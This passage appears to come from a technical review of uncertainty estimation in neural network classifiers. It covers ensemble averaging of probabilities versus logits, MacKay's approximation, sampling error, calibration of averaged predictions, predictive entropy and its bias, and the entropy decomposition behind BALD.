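Their results on corrupted images are more serious. They added heavy random noise to Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, so that the classifier would get them wrong, and measured its confidence. For the combination of dropout and an ensemble, the mean confidence on these images was 51% with averaged probabilities and 95% with averaged logits. The chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen one of these errors (the AUROC) was 0.85 with averaged probabilities and 0.42 with averaged logits, which is worse than guessing.

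Njieutcheu Tassi (2024), in *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to traffic signs and to a fourth way of building an ensemble. Logit averaging reduced the calibration error in all 16 combinations of method and data set, but all 16 used strong regularisation. Njieutcheu Tassi also found that noisy images can make logits larger, and large logits dominate a mean of logits. The thesis recommends averaging probabilities wherever errors are dangerous.

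Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham (2023) note in *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data* that both conventions remain in use for deep ensembles. They cite theoretical work that finds different benefits for each, and knew of no earlier systematic comparison on imbalanced data, where some classes have far fewer examples than others.

### Spread that cancels

Adding the same number to all the logits of a sample does not change the result of either rule, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (6, 0), (106, 100) and (−94, −100) all give class A a probability of 0.998, although each class's logit differs by up to 200 between samples.

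For two classes, the relevant quantity is the variance of A's lead over B. If the logits have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, this variance is

$$v = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A \sigma_B.$$

When both logits have a standard deviation of 4, $v$ is 32 if they are uncorrelated, 16 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0 if it is 1. So the averaged prediction depends on the correlation between the logits as well as their separate variances.

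### MacKay's approximation

Suppose A's lead is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The averaged probability of A is then the mean of $\sigma(x)$ over this distribution. The integral has no closed form, but a simple formula comes close:

$$\bar p_A \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

The formula is usually named after David MacKay, who used it for neural networks in 1992, though *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) credits it to a 1990 paper by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen. Its derivation has three steps.

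1. Replace the sigmoid by a curve of nearly the same shape, $\Phi(\lambda x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The slopes of the two curves at zero are $1/4$ and $\lambda/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so they match when $\lambda^2 = \pi/8$.
2. Average the new curve over the Gaussian lead. $\Phi(\lambda x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable $\epsilon$ falls below $\lambda x$. With $x$ random too, the condition is that $\epsilon - \lambda(x - m)$ falls below $\lambda m$. The left side is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1 + \lambda^2 v$, so the average is exactly $\Phi\big(\lambda m / \sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 v}\big)$.
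3. Turn $\Phi$ back into a sigmoid with the same replacement.

If $m = 4$ and there is no spread, the probability of A is $\sigma(4) = 0.982$. With the same $m$ and $v = 16$, the divisor is $\sqrt{1 + 2\pi} = 2.70$, which reduces the lead from 4 to 1.48 and confidence to about 0.82 (0.815 by the formula, 0.819 by numerical integration). In the example of two logits with standard deviations of 4, the formula gives 0.982 for a correlation of 1, 0.815 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.748 for uncorrelated logits.

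The divisor is never less than one, so spread always pulls the forecast towards one half. Dividing by it never changes the sign of the lead, so for a Gaussian lead the averaged prediction and logit averaging favour the same class. They can disagree only if the distribution of the lead is lopsided, as in the three-sample example, where the leads are 6, −2 and −2, with mean 0.667 and variance 14.2. MacKay's formula gives A a probability of 0.565, but its averaged probability is 0.412, so replacing the samples with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance changes the predicted class.

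How much this matters depends on the model. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, the lead is exactly Gaussian, but randomness in earlier layers makes it non-Gaussian. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues, 2026) compared the sampled outputs of regression networks that had a random ReLU layer with Gaussians fitted to their mean and variance. The comparison used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For layers of 128 units, the distance averaged 0.017 and reached 0.064 at the worst input. In a second test, the Gaussian methods were accurate where there was training data but underestimated the uncertainty in a gap in the data.

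### Why confidence levels off far from the data

In the previous section, the averaged probability of a network with a random last layer settled near 0.84 far from the data, in the case where the mean lead equals one standard deviation. MacKay's formula shows how it gets there. Suppose the mean lead at distance $d$ is $ad$ and its standard deviation is $bd$. Then

$$\frac{ad}{\sqrt{1 + \pi b^2 d^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{a}{b}\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}} \approx 1.6\,\frac{a}{b} \quad \text{as } d \to \infty.$$

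The numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to distance, so their ratio approaches a constant. With $a = b = 1$, the probabilities are as follows.

| Distance | Fixed weights | Random last-layer weights (MacKay's formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.831 |

The formula's limit of 0.831 is slightly below the exact value, $\Phi(1) = 0.841$. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) applies the argument of Kristiadi and colleagues to a softmax over many classes and describes the result as a safety net for inputs far from the training data.

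That description is generous, because a limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. If the mean lead grows three times as fast as its standard deviation, the exact limit is $\Phi(3) = 0.9987$. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) raised this problem themselves in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. In a Bayesian ReLU network with finitely many features, the variance of the output grows only with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation and the mean both grow linearly, and the network can remain overconfident. The averaged probability falls to one half only if the standard deviation grows faster than the mean, and they add infinitely many features to achieve this.

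### How many samples are enough

A user who draws the samples again gets a slightly different averaged prediction. The probability of a class in any one sample lies between 0 and 1, and a quantity within that range has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The largest value occurs when half of the samples give 0 and the other half give 1. The mean of $S$ independent samples therefore has a standard error of at most

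$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{S}}.$$

This bound is 0.16 for 10 samples, 0.05 for 100 and 0.016 for 1,000, regardless of the network or the number of classes. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The actual error is often smaller than the bound. For a Gaussian lead with $m = 4$ and $v = 16$, the probability of A has a standard deviation of 0.30 across samples, so 100 samples give an error of 0.03. Samples that depend on each other reduce the error less than the same number of independent samples. This applies to the 1,000 draws in the histopathology study, which form a chain where each draw starts from the last.

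Sampling error can also change the predicted class. Suppose a model's logits for classes A and B are (6, 0) a third of the time and (0, 2) otherwise. With unlimited samples, the averaged softmax output gives B a probability of 0.588. With 10 samples, there is a 21% chance that at least five have logits (6, 0), which makes the average favour A. With 100 samples, the chance of this error is about 2%.

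For a rare class, an error that is small in absolute terms can be huge relative to the class's probability. Thompson and colleagues give an extreme example from a model that predicts the size of French motor insurance claims. For drivers with a bad claims history, an average over 1,000 samples of the weights underestimated the probability of a claim above €80,000 by a factor of 100 million, and the estimate converged only with $10^{11}$ samples. Nearly all of the probability came from rare settings of the weights that 1,000 samples almost never included. A classifier can have the same problem with an important class that only rare settings of the weights make likely.

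The logarithm also turns sampling noise into a bias. By the convexity argument used for log loss, the expected log loss of an average over a few samples is higher than that of the exact average. A test with 10 samples therefore makes a model look somewhat worse than it is, so comparisons between models should use the same number of samples for each.

### Closed forms that replace the samples

Sampling takes little computation when one run of the network supplies a Gaussian distribution over the logits, but a lot when every sample needs another run. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) found that drawing 1,000 logit vectors takes about 7% as much computation as one run of ResNet-50, a medium-sized image classifier. The share is larger for small networks on embedded devices, and sampling takes more computation as the number of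 classes grows.

Most closed-form methods replace only these draws, which take little compute. The simplest extends MacKay's formula to many classes by dividing each mean logit by $\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma_c^2/8}$, where $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of that logit, and applying the softmax to the results. This ignores correlations between logits. For mean logits of 4 for A and 0 for B, each with a standard deviation of 4, it gives A a probability of 0.815 whatever the correlation is. The correct probability is about 0.75 if the logits are uncorrelated and 0.982 if they are perfectly correlated. If the variances differ between classes, the result also changes when the same constant is added to every mean logit, although the softmax itself does not. With variances of 16 for A and 0 for B, the method gives A the higher probability when the mean logits are (4, 0), but B the higher probability when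 they are (14, 10).

Mucsányi and colleagues start from the structure of the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The exponential of a Gaussian logit has the exact mean $e^{\mu_c + \sigma_c^2/2}$, so one can approximate the average softmax output by dividing this mean by the sum of such means over the classes. This replaces the mean of a ratio with a ratio of means, which is exact only if the total never varies and can be badly wrong for the softmax. If all variances are equal, they cancel, and the forecast for mean logits of 4 and 0 stays at 0.982 however large the uncorrelated noise is.

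Their remedy is to change the output function. In place of the exponential, they use a sigmoid for each class and then normalise:

$$\bar p_c \approx \frac{q_c}{\sum_k q_k}, \qquad q_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_c}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma_c^2/8}}\right).$$

A sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, so a few extreme draws can't dominate its mean as they can with an exponential. Mucsányi and colleagues proved a two-part bound on the error. One part comes from MacKay's approximation and doesn't grow with the number of classes. The other shrinks as the total of the class scores becomes less variable. The network has to be trained with the new output function, because the same logits now give different probabilities. Without noise, for example, logits of 4 and 0 give A a probability of 0.663, compared with 0.982 under softmax.

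On the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to a network with sigmoid outputs and compared the closed form with sampling. The calibration error was 1.01% for the closed form, 1.65% for 10 samples, and 1.53% for both 100 and 1,000 samples. The closed form only approximates the average that sampling estimates, and sampling had stopped improving at 100 samples, so the closed form's lower calibration error must come from its approximation error, which happened to shift the confidences in a helpful direction. With the Gaussian curve $\Phi$ in place of the sigmoid, the two methods were practically equal, at 1.14% for the closed form and 1.12% to 1.18% for sampling. These results are better evidence that the closed form doesn't worsen calibration than that it improves it. The closed form still ignores correlations between classes, which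 Mucsányi and colleagues name as its limitation.

Another approach is to remove the softmax from the training objective. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) treats the label as separate yes-or-no observations, one per class, and models each with the standard normal CDF $\Phi$. This surrogate also gives some probability to labels with no class or several classes, so the method treats the actual classifier as the surrogate conditioned on exactly one class being active.

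Other researchers try to avoid running the network repeatedly. The Probabilistic Forward Pass, in the version of Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025), assumes that every unit's output is Gaussian and computes its mean and variance layer by layer, so a single, more complex run replaces many ordinary ones. On the small processors of embedded devices, it was up to 3,900 times faster than sampling when the network handled few images at a time. Its logits are Gaussian, so averaging the softmax outputs still requires a few quick draws or one of the closed forms.

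Thompson and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by computing the exact output distribution of one random ReLU layer from its characteristic function, a transform that turns sums of independent variables into products. This gives exact training objectives for several kinds of regression, but not for classification, where the average of the log softmax has no closed form either. They train on a lower bound instead:

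$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathrm{softmax}(z)_y\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[z_y] - \log \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[e^{z_k}\big].$$

On CIFAR-100, the method's calibration error was 3.1%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network of the same shape and 4.8% for Bayes by Backprop. Its log loss was slightly worse than the ordinary network's (0.790 against 0.782). On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 2.5%, compared with 1.3% for the last-layer Laplace approximation.

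According to *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation*, no closed form for $\bar p$ has become standard for Bayesian networks in general. Gillis and Trappenberg list the last-layer Laplace approximation among the methods that can use either a closed form or sampling, with the closed form as the usual choice, while Monte Carlo dropout relies on sampling. A closed form for $\bar p$ is enough to compute the predictive entropy, which depends only on $\bar p$, but measuring how much individual samples disagree requires drawing samples or approximating the whole second-order distribution.

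## The entropy of the averaged prediction

Predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$. The three samples with logits (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2) gave averaged probabilities of 0.412 for class A and 0.588 for class B, so their predictive entropy is 0.678 nats, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693. No single sample has an entropy above 0.37. Entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies.

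Like any entropy over $C$ classes, the predictive entropy lies between 0 and $\ln C$. It is near zero only if nearly every sample gives almost all its probability to the same class. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, call this entropy the most widely accepted measure of predictive uncertainty, but note that it has critics.

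### Other one-number scores

Two of the three other common scores also depend only on the averaged prediction. They are the highest averaged probability and the margin, which is the gap between the two highest averaged probabilities. The two five-class forecasts below have the same highest probability.

| Forecast | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.673 |
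| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.228 |

The first forecast is more uncertain than the second by margin, but less uncertain by entropy. Such disagreements can't happen with only two classes, because the larger probability determines both the margin and the entropy. With many classes, they can be large. If the highest probability is 0.6 and there are 1,000 classes, the entropy can range from 0.673, when one other class has the remaining 0.4, to 3.44, when the other 999 classes share it equally.

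The third score, the variation ratio, counts votes. Each sample votes for its most probable class, and the ratio is the share of samples that did not vote for the winner. In the three-sample example it is 1/3. It ignores how strongly each sample favours its class. If every sample gives (0.51, 0.49), the variation ratio is 0. If half of them give (0.49, 0.51) instead, it is 0.5, the highest possible value for two classes. The predictive entropy is 0.693 in both cases. (In another version each sample casts its vote at random according to its own probabilities. With many samples that ratio approaches one minus the highest averaged probability.)

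One minus the forecast's highest probability estimates how often its most probable class will be wrong, while the forecast's entropy estimates its log loss.

### The log loss to expect

Take all the inputs that receive the same averaged prediction $\bar p$, and let $q_c$ be the fraction of them that turn out to belong to class $c$. Their average log loss is

$$-\sum_{c} q_c \ln \bar p_c .$$

If the averaged prediction is calibrated, $q$ equals $\bar p$ and this expression is the predictive entropy. An entropy of 0.678 then means that the log loss will average 0.678 over many such inputs, which is the expected loss in the previous section's three-sample example.

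Researchers often test calibration only by checking whether the favoured class is right as often as its probability implies. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) distinguishes this from calibration of all the class probabilities. The weaker property doesn't guarantee that the entropy equals the average log loss. If the forecast is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the favoured class is right 60% of the time, as forecast, but the entropy is 0.898 and the average log loss is 1.118.

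A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Wu and Gales point out that a model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. The entropy of its prediction equals its average loss but is the same for every input, so it can't distinguish one input from another.

When calibration fails, the entropy can be far from the loss in either direction. With two classes:

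| Forecast for the favoured class | How often it occurs | Entropy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 0.199 | 0.787 |
| 0.75 | 95% | 0.562 | 0.343 |

The overconfident model in the second row has four times the loss that its entropy implies.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, asked when a second model can estimate a classifier's loss better than the classifier's own entropy does. They studied two-class problems with any proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Each such loss has its own version of entropy. For squared error it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class. They proved that a second model given only the classifier's prediction can improve on the entropy only if the classifier is miscalibrated.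 A second model that is also given the input can improve on it only if the classifier is miscalibrated within some group of inputs that the second model can identify. In their experiments, the second model's advantage grew with the classifier's calibration error within groups.

When a network has an extra output trained to predict its own loss, either that output predicts the loss little better than the entropy does, or the main output still has errors that training could remove. The extra output can help more if it has information that the classifier lacked. For example, a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier may also have the patient's history.

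A uniform forecast is an exception to the link with calibration. With two classes, a forecast of one half has a log loss of 0.693 whichever class occurs, so its entropy equals its log loss even if the forecast is badly miscalibrated. The same holds for any number of classes.

### Averaging calibrated members

The averaged prediction is therefore the one that needs to be calibrated, and calibrating the samples does not achieve this. Suppose two classes are equally common, and two networks each use a different clue about an input. Each clue points to the right class 80% of the time, independently of the other. Both networks are calibrated, because each gives a probability of 0.8 to the class its clue favours.

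The clues agree on 68% of inputs. On these, the averaged prediction gives the shared choice a probability of 0.8, but that choice is right 94% of the time, because two independent clues are better evidence than one. On the other 32% the average is 0.5, which is correct. Over all inputs, each network has an entropy and a log loss of 0.500. Averaging improves the predictions, lowering the log loss to 0.429, but makes them look more uncertain, raising the mean entropy to 0.562.

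This happens whenever calibrated members disagree. Calibration makes each member's mean entropy equal to its mean log loss. Averaging the members' predictions can only raise the entropy, by concavity, and can only lower the log loss, by the inequality in the previous section. The entropy of the averaged prediction therefore overstates its log loss, and the gap grows as the members disagree more.

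Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived the counterpart for squared error with two classes. Their score is the squared error minus $p(1-p)$, averaged over inputs. It is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging the members' probabilities lowers the score by exactly twice the variance of those probabilities, half from the smaller error and half from the larger $p(1-p)$. Wu and Gales similarly conclude that if the members are calibrated on the same groups of inputs and the ensemble is calibrated too, the ensemble can be no more accurate than its members are on average. So if members calibrated in this way gain accuracy from averaging, the ensemble has to be underconfident.

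Statisticians who combine expert forecasts knew of this problem before deep ensembles existed, and they call the plain average a linear opinion pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) reports a 2004 proof by Hora that any nontrivial weighted average of two calibrated density forecasts (forecasts of a continuous quantity) is uncalibrated. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Hora also showed that pooling can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three forecasters whose pooled forecast has an expected variance of about 4.17 and an expected squared error of 2.83. The two would be equal for a calibrated forecast.

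Neural networks are usually overconfident, which is why ensembles have a reputation for good calibration. Rahaman and Thiery's results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, show both effects. To temperature-scale an average, they divide its log probabilities by the temperature, because averaging probabilities doesn't produce logits.

| Prediction | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Log loss |
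|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Average of those networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Average first, then one temperature | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Averaging overconfident networks reduced the calibration error. Averaging the well-calibrated ones multiplied it by six and made the forecast severely underconfident. Fitting the temperature after averaging fixed most of this and gave the lowest log loss. The fitted temperature was below 1 in all the experiments, so it sharpened the averaged forecast. The effect also occurs with Monte Carlo dropout. On CIFAR-100, with networks trained on blends of pairs of images, the calibration error was 4.9% for single runs and 9.1% for their average.

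Later studies mostly agree. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, found that temperature-scaling four CIFAR-10 networks separately improved their individual calibration but worsened the calibration of their average. A shared temperature, chosen to minimise the log loss of the average, improved calibration on three of four tasks, often modestly, and worsened it on the fourth, a small data set of graphs.

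In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained 100 networks to forecast the phase of El Niño in climate simulations. The networks were well calibrated, but the ensemble had a higher calibration error than almost all of them. The ensemble was underconfident mainly at short forecast ranges. Using a separate temperature for each forecast range reduced its calibration error to within the spread of the members' errors.

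Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that a single temperature can't fix an ensemble that is underconfident on ordinary inputs and overconfident on inputs far from the training data, because lowering it helps with the first problem and worsens the second. Their method fits two constants, one that divides every member's logits and one that scales each member's distance from the mean logits. The second constant mostly affects forecasts on which the members disagree. On text classification, the method lowered the log loss by up to 15% compared with the other calibration methods they tested, and five members calibrated this way could do better than 50 with a single temperature. The method fits both constants on ordinary held-out examples, so it has to extrapolate to very unusual inputs.

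Temperature scaling can also change the order of the entropies when there are more than two classes. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. For the two five-class forecasts in the earlier table, this lowers the first entropy from 0.673 to 0.617 and the second from 1.228 to 0.464, so the forecast with many small rival probabilities goes from having the higher entropy to having the lower one.

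### Too few samples make the entropy too low

The previous section gave the random error in the averaged probabilities. Their entropy also has a systematic error: it is too low on average, again because entropy is concave. Redrawing the samples moves the averaged probabilities around their long-run values, and the resulting increases in entropy are smaller than the decreases.

Let $\pi_c$ be the probability that the average approaches with unlimited samples, and let $v_c$ be the variance of class $c$'s probability from sample to sample. The average of $S$ independent samples has variance $v_c/S$, and the second derivative of $-p \ln p$ is $-1/p$. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

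$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\bar p)\big] \;\approx\; H(\pi) - \frac{1}{2S}\sum_{c}\frac{v_c}{\pi_c}.$$

The bias is zero if all samples agree and largest if each sample puts all its probability on one class. In that case $v_c = \pi_c(1-\pi_c)$ and the sum is $C-1$, so the bias is about $(C-1)/2S$. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) and *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) both give this as the standard correction for estimating entropy from counts.

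If each sample is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, the true predictive entropy is 0.693. Two samples are equally likely to agree, which gives an entropy of 0, or disagree, which gives 0.693, so the expected estimate is 0.347. Five samples split 4–1 in either direction with probability 10/32 (entropy 0.500), split 3–2 in either direction with probability 20/32 (entropy 0.673), and are otherwise unanimous (entropy 0).

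| Samples | Expected estimate | Approximation by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.443 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.643 |
| 100 | 0.688 | 0.688 |

The formula is a poor approximation for one or two samples and a good one from about ten. In a less extreme case, a model's logits are (6, 0) a third of the time and (0, 2) otherwise. The sum in the formula is then 0.708, so ten samples underestimate the entropy of 0.678 by about 0.035 on average.

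This error can change how inputs rank, because it is largest where the samples disagree most. Suppose every sample for one input gives (0.7, 0.3), an entropy of 0.611 with no bias. With five samples, this input ranks on average above the one whose samples flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the second has the higher true entropy. A user can estimate the bias from the variance of the samples and add it back, but this fails when there are only a few samples and they all happen to agree, because their variance is then zero.

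The underestimate grows with the number of classes. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* drew samples from uniform distributions and found that the shortfall at moderate sample sizes grew with the number of outcomes. If every sample puts all its probability on one class, the average of $S$ samples has an entropy of at most $\ln S$. With ten such samples, the estimate is at most 2.3 nats, even if the true entropy over 1,000 classes is 6.9 nats.

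The entropy of a five-network deep ensemble is exactly the entropy of that ensemble's forecast. It has this downward bias only as an estimate of the entropy of a very large ensemble of networks trained the same way. In McAfee and Barnes's experiments, the forecasts improved up to about 10 to 20 networks and then levelled off, and the measured disagreement grew as the forecasts improved.

### Abstaining, choosing data to label and flagging unfamiliar inputs

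A classifier can answer when the entropy is below a threshold and otherwise abstain, passing the input to a person or a larger model. This requires the entropy to be higher on the inputs the classifier gets wrong. Only the ranking of inputs matters, so a miscalibrated score can work well, but the user then has to find the threshold by trial on labelled examples. If the forecast is calibrated, the user can set the threshold in advance, at the highest expected log loss the application can tolerate.

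If every mistake is equally bad, one minus the highest probability is a more direct score than entropy. Suppose two calibrated forecasts are (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0). Choosing the most probable class is wrong 40% of the time for the first and 50% for the second. But the first has an entropy of 1.228 nats and the second 0.693, so rejecting predictions with entropy above 1 nat would remove only the first, which is less likely to be wrong.

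Mohan, Scaife and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, tested how well predictive entropy tracks the error rate. They grouped the 104 galaxies in a test set by entropy, rescaled entropy and error rate to run from 0 to 1, and measured the average gap between them. The gap ranged from 9.7% to 30.5% depending on the prior over the weights, while the classification error ranged only from 11.6% to 17.3%. The choice of prior evidently matters, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a nonzero gap. A calibrated two-class forecast of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time, which rescales to 0.2, while its entropy rescales to 0.47.

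The score should also match the model that makes the decision. If a user answers with only the first of the three samples, which gives A a probability of 0.998, and the averaged prediction is calibrated, the expected log loss is 3.53, but the entropy of the average is still 0.678. Schweighofer and colleagues found experimentally that, on inputs like the training data, uncertainty measures work best when they match the predicting model.

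In active learning, a user with a large unlabelled collection and a small budget labels the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores and trains on them. Good calibration is of little use here, because the score has to be high where a label would improve the model. Predictive entropy can be as high for a photograph too blurred to identify as for an unfamiliar animal, so the budget may be spent on blurred photographs. Using few samples makes this worse, because the resulting bias lowers the scores of inputs on which the samples disagree.

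To flag unfamiliar inputs, the entropy has to be higher on inputs unlike the training data than on ordinary ones. The log-loss interpretation doesn't apply to an input that belongs to none of the classes, such as a picture of a shirt given to a digit classifier, because no label is correct. Ordinary training doesn't push the entropy up on such inputs either. Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured how far each test image lay from the nearest training image. The entropy rose with distance, as it should, but overconfidence rose too, which means the entropy rose too slowly.

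They also compared the median entropy on CIFAR-10 test images with the median on visually different classes from CIFAR-100. The gap was 0.359 for the plain ensemble and 0.521 after they fitted a temperature to the average. The larger gap does not necessarily mean that entropy separates the two sets better, because a temperature below 1 also changes the spread of the entropies on both sets, and they may overlap at least as much as before.

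Valdenegro-Toro takes a dropout network trained on handwritten digits and compares the entropy of its predictions for digits and for pictures of clothing. Some predictions for clothing have very low entropy and some for digits have high entropy, so no threshold separates the two sets completely. This overlap limits the use of entropy for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

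## What predictive entropy mixes together

Suppose a network with random weights classifies two photographs as cat or dog. The first is badly blurred, and every sample of the weights gives it the probabilities (0.5, 0.5). The second is sharp but shows an unusual animal, and half of the samples give it (1, 0) while the other half give it (0, 1). The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both photographs, so both have a predictive entropy of 0.693 nats, although the samples agree on the first and disagree on the second. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that epistemic uncertainty is "averaged out" when one averages over models, so the result doesn't show this difference.

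### One label and two labels

The difference doesn't matter to someone who bets once on the label of each photograph. The chance of winning depends only on the averaged prediction, so every bet has the same odds on both photographs, and the expected log loss is also the same.

The two photographs differ once there is a second label. Suppose two people label each photograph independently, and the true label probabilities are those of one of the samples. Both people choose "cat" with probability 0.25 for the blurred photograph and 0.5 for the unusual animal, where the two labels always agree. With 100 independent labels, the expected number of "cat" labels is 50 in either case. For the blurred photograph the number falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time, but for the unusual animal it is either 0 or 100.

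*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates this with two forecasters of a coin. One believes each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. The other believes the coin either always lands heads (probability 2/3) or always lands tails (probability 1/3). Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1/59,049, while the second still gives it 1/3. A test that scores one toss at a time gives both forecasters the same score, even if only one is right.

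The probability that two independent labels are both class $c$ is the mean of $(p_c^{(s)})^2$ over the samples, which equals $\bar p_c^2 + v_c$, where $v_c$ is the variance of the class's probability across samples. For the three samples with logits (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2), the averaged probability of A is 0.412 and its square is 0.170, but the probability of two A labels is 0.341. If the first label is A, the probability that the second is also A rises from 0.412 to 0.828.

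The two photographs also differ in how much we would learn about the weights from a label. Every sample gives the blurred photograph the same probabilities, so its label cannot make one weight setting more plausible than another. A label for the unusual animal would rule out half of the weight settings.

### Splitting the entropy

The predictive entropy is exactly the sum of the average entropy of the individual samples' predictions and a term that measures how much those predictions disagree.

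1. The averaged prediction is the mean of the samples, so its entropy is also a mean over samples:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(-\sum_c p_c^{(s)} \ln \bar p_c\Big).$$

2. In each term, replace $\ln \bar p_c$ with $\ln p_c^{(s)} - \ln\big(p_c^{(s)}/\bar p_c\big)$.
3. Collect the two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H\big(p^{(s)}\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\sum_c p_c^{(s)} \ln \frac{p_c^{(s)}}{\bar p_c}}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

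The expected entropy is the mean of the samples' own entropies. The second term is the mean KL divergence of the samples from their average, which is never negative and is zero only if all samples agree. It is the mutual information between the label and the weights, the average amount by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other.

For the blurred photograph, the expected entropy is 0.693 and the mutual information is 0. For the unusual animal, the expected entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 0.693. The three-sample example falls between these two cases.

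| | Probabilities of A and B | Entropy | Divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 0.998, 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.869 |
| Sample 2 | 0.119, 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.208 |
| Sample 3 | 0.119, 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.208 |
| Average | 0.412, 0.588 | 0.249 | 0.428 |

Before rounding, the two averages in the last row add up to the predictive entropy, 0.678. About 63% of the entropy comes from disagreement, and sample 1 alone accounts for two thirds of that disagreement.

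Most authors interpret the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The two terms sum to the predictive entropy whatever the samples represent, but this interpretation is disputed. For example, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict between models more than ignorance.

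### From choosing questions to naming uncertainties

The identity is a standard result of information theory. It entered machine learning through active learning, where Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used it to make an older idea practical. The idea, which goes back to the 1950s, is to label the input that is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior over the parameters the most:

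$$H(w \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(w \mid D, x, y)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $x$ the candidate input and $y$ its unknown label. Computing this directly requires measuring the entropy of a distribution over a great many parameters, and updating that distribution for every candidate input and every possible label. With 10,000 candidate photographs and ten classes, that is 100,000 updates.

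Houlsby and colleagues noted that the expression is a mutual information, which is symmetric, so it also equals

$$H(y \mid x, D) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(y \mid x, w)\big].$$

This form needs only the entropies of class probabilities under the current posterior. It is large where the average prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions, so they named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. They argued that choosing the input with the highest predictive entropy fails for classification because it can keep selecting inputs near the boundary between classes or where the labels are noisy.

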